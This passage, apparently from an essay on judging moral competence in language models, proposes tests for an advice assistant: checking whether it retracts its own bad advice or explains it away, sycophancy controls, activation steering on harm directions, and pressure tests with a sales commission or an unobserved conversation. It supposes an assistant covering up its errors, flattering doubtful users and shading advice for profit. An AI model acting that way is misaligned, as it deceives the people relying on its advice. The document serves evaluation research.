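One good reply proves little, so the developer should test the model on more letters. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* suggests a way to choose them, by varying the kind of moral concern and, separately, the social setting, from close relations to distant ones. The developer should also give the same letters to the model from before it was trained on the counselor's replies. If the earlier model does equally well, the training added only a manner. If it does worse, the training taught or brought out an ability that extends beyond letters about awkward truths.

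One test starts from bad advice that the assistant itself has given. The developer can sample its replies to the man's letter until some of them advise silence. If one reply in 100 does, 1,000 samples will yield about ten. She should not write the bad advice herself, because the assistant may correct unfamiliar sentences more readily than its own. She then continues each conversation with a neutral message from the man: "Thanks. She signs on Friday." If the assistant retracts its advice at this point, it has noticed the error without help. If it retracts the advice only after he mentions the smell in the cellar, it needed a new fact to notice the error. If it explains the smell away, it is covering up the error.

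The test must also send the same messages after good advice, because many models tend to go along with the user. A model that withdraws anything when the user sounds doubtful would do very well on the first half of the test, where the advice is bad. If an assistant retracts 90% of its bad advice and 80% of its good advice, only the 10-point difference can count as recovery.

If an assistant does well on the pairs but badly on the piano, it has learned the counselor's rule, and a company could use it for letters about awkward truths. If it follows guilt in the pairs but gives good advice about the piano, that would suggest it had decent judgment beforehand and picked up a bad cue from her letters. An assistant that fails only in the conversation is fit to answer single letters. Passing all the tests would be good evidence of competence in the modest sense, over the range of letters the developer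 thought to write.

### Looking inside the model

The machine in Block's argument differs from a person in how it arrives at its answers, which is a reason to look at how models arrive at theirs. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites an early finding by Schramowski and colleagues that the internal representations of models such as GPT-3 contain a direction that agrees well with people's ratings of how acceptable various phrases are. But a model can contain such a direction without using it to produce its answers.

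Interventions give better evidence. In 2025, Wang and colleagues strengthened or weakened the toxic-character feature in versions of GPT-4o, and the models' behavior changed with it. But the feature is coarse, and the result doesn't show that a model can make finer distinctions, such as telling a flooded cellar from an unloved portrait.

A researcher could apply the method to the counselor's assistant. She would use the paired letters to compute the average difference in the model's internal activity between letters with harm and letters without. She would then add this difference to the model's activity while it reads a harmless letter, and see whether it now advises telling. She would do the same with the difference for guilt, and with a random change of equal size as a control. If only the harm difference changes the advice, the assistant's verdicts depend on something that goes with harm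 across many kinds of letter. If the harm difference has no effect, that is only weak evidence against such a dependence, because she may have failed to isolate the right activity.

Such evidence could also help with a question that Libert and colleagues leave open, which is whether the models whose verdicts shifted with the wording have a steady policy that the wording obscures or no underlying policy. Their behavior is compatible with both. If the internal signal for harm stayed the same across paraphrases while the verdict changed, further training would have something steady to build on. If the signal changed too, it would look more sensible to restrict how and where the model is used, as Libert and colleagues suggest for models with no underlying policy.

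### Reliable conduct and the right motive

A company that only needs good advice doesn't have to know how the advice is produced, as long as the work is familiar. If 3,000 letters drawn at random from the mail produce no bad advice, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad advice is below about one in 1,000, whether the advice comes from a wise assistant, a lucky shortcut or Block's machine. That bound is no longer guaranteed if the kind of mail changes. May and his co-authors call competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", so even a company that cares only about conduct has a reason to ask what produces it.

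The opposite view is that no amount of good conduct would make the assistant virtuous, because Aristotle's just person also chooses just acts for their own sake. Evidence from inside the model does not obviously help here. The researcher might show that the assistant's verdicts depend on what will harm people, but a swindler's choice of victim depends on that too. May, who asks only for sensitivity to the right reasons, doesn't believe current systems have even that, though he thinks future ones might.

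Tests can still reveal something about motive, because different motives lead to different behavior when honesty conflicts with another aim. The developer could tell the assistant that the company earns a commission on the house, or that nobody will ever read the conversation, and compare its advice with what it gave before. If the assistant now describes the flooding as less serious, it already had some other aim or easily acquired one. If its advice never changes under any such pressure, it protects the man's sister as well as he could want any adviser to. It may still not care about her, in which case he would be wrong to think it did, and Aristotle would not call it virtuous.
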